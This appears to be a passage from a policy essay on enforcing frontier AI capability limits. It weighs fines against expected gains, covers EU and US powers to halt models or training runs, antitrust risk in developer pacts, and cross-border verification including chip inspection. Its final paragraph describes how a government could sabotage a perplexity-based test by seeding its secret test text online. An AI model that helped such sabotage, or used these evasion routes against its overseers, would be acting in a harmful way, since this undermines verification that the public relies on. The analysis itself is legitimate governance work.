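At present, the most likely consequence of a failure is lost business. A certification body can withdraw a certificate, and customers who require one can go elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues suggest adding to this commercial pressure by barring developers without an adequate audit from selling to public bodies, such as a health service or a defence ministry, and by having insurers charge more to companies that nobody has examined.

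Suppose customers worth $300 million a year insist on a certificate, and Ostler expects an extra $2 billion from exceeding the limit before its competitors do. Losing the certificate would not deter it, but a large enough fine might. With a 20% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $10 billion for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain. If better audits raised that chance to 80%, the threshold would fall to $2.5 billion. SB 53 caps its fines at $1 million, so for a developer of this size the law depends almost entirely on the company wanting to be seen to obey it.

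A developer can't treat an order to stop as a price, as it might a fine. The EU has a limited power to issue such orders. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but the article does not mention halting a training run. In the United States, TechCentral treats the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 in the early summer as proof that Washington can shut down the most powerful models overnight. Critics of Hassabis's plan told the same outlet that it might leave the government with that power and only make the process smoother. Developers may well prefer the smoother process, since a published test would at least let them know in advance what would trigger a shutdown.

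Amodei's proposed law would go furthest, because regulators could also block a training run. This is the only one of these remedies that prevents the model from existing, and the one for which a mistaken test costs the most. If Ostler's computing cluster costs $5 million a day and a second laboratory needs ten days to repeat a disputed measurement, a false alarm costs $50 million. Regulators will hesitate to order a stop unless the standard already specifies who repeats the test, how quickly, and what the developer may do in the meantime.

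### Agreements between competitors

If developers set the limit themselves, they may violate competition law. A promise by the largest AI companies not to build better models for now would be an agreement between competitors to hold back a product. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and private parties harmed by one can sue for three times their losses.

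Good intentions are not a reliable defence under US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held, in effect, that competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is bad for the public. Developers who agreed on a capability limit could argue that they would still compete on price and on everything else below the limit, and that agreed technical standards are common and often lawful. They might win, but their lawyers would have to advise them before a court had ruled on the question.

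European law has a similar prohibition but exempts agreements that promote technical or economic progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit. A pact to pause technical progress does not fit this exemption easily, although its members could argue that safer technology is a form of progress.

Companies can also misuse a safety standard against a rival. In the 1980s, manufacturers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its model code. The Supreme Court refused to give the manufacturers immunity from competition law. An authority run by three of the largest AI developers would face the same suspicion if smaller companies could not afford its tests. Desai also raises the question of what an assessment would cost small developers that need one.

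To lower the antitrust risk, an independent laboratory could collect the measurements and tell the other signatories only whether a model had passed, so that companies don't exchange commercial secrets. Membership could also be open to any developer. The safest course is for a legislature to set the limit or exempt the agreement, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring with one another. Developers who want a shared limit therefore have a practical reason to ask for a law, even if they would rather write the rules themselves.

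### Verification across borders

American law would still not cover developers who neither work nor sell in the United States. Hassabis wants his tests to cover every frontier model regardless of origin, but TechCentral notes that he does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit theirs. Refusing them access to the US market would affect companies that sell there, but it would do much less about a model whose weights anyone can download.

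The two countries' developers also disagree about what makes AI safe. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access rather than technological barriers. When Amodei called in September for developers to slow down, Chinese state media described the proposal as a disguised attempt to hold back China's progress, according to Exame. OpenAI has welcomed the dialogue between the two governments, but NDTV Profit does not name China among the members of OpenAI's proposed network.

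Any agreement with China would have to allow for the possibility that either side might cheat, and AAL-4 is meant for that situation. Brundage and colleagues propose using several audit teams that don't rely on the same tools or people. Inspectors would visit sites at short notice and take some chips apart to look for tampering, and whistleblowers could earn a reward for reporting computers that a developer hadn't disclosed. Governments would probably have to take part, since private auditors can't enter another country's data centres or see secret intelligence about them.

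The test would need protection from misuse by either government. Under a limit based on perplexity, a model that has trained on the test text is more likely to fail, because it predicts that text better. A government that held the secret test files could plant them on public websites, tell its own developers to filter them out, and wait for the other side's models to train on them and fail. Each government might therefore insist on holding part of the test set, and on retesting with fresh text whenever a model passed on the part it held but failed on the other government's part.
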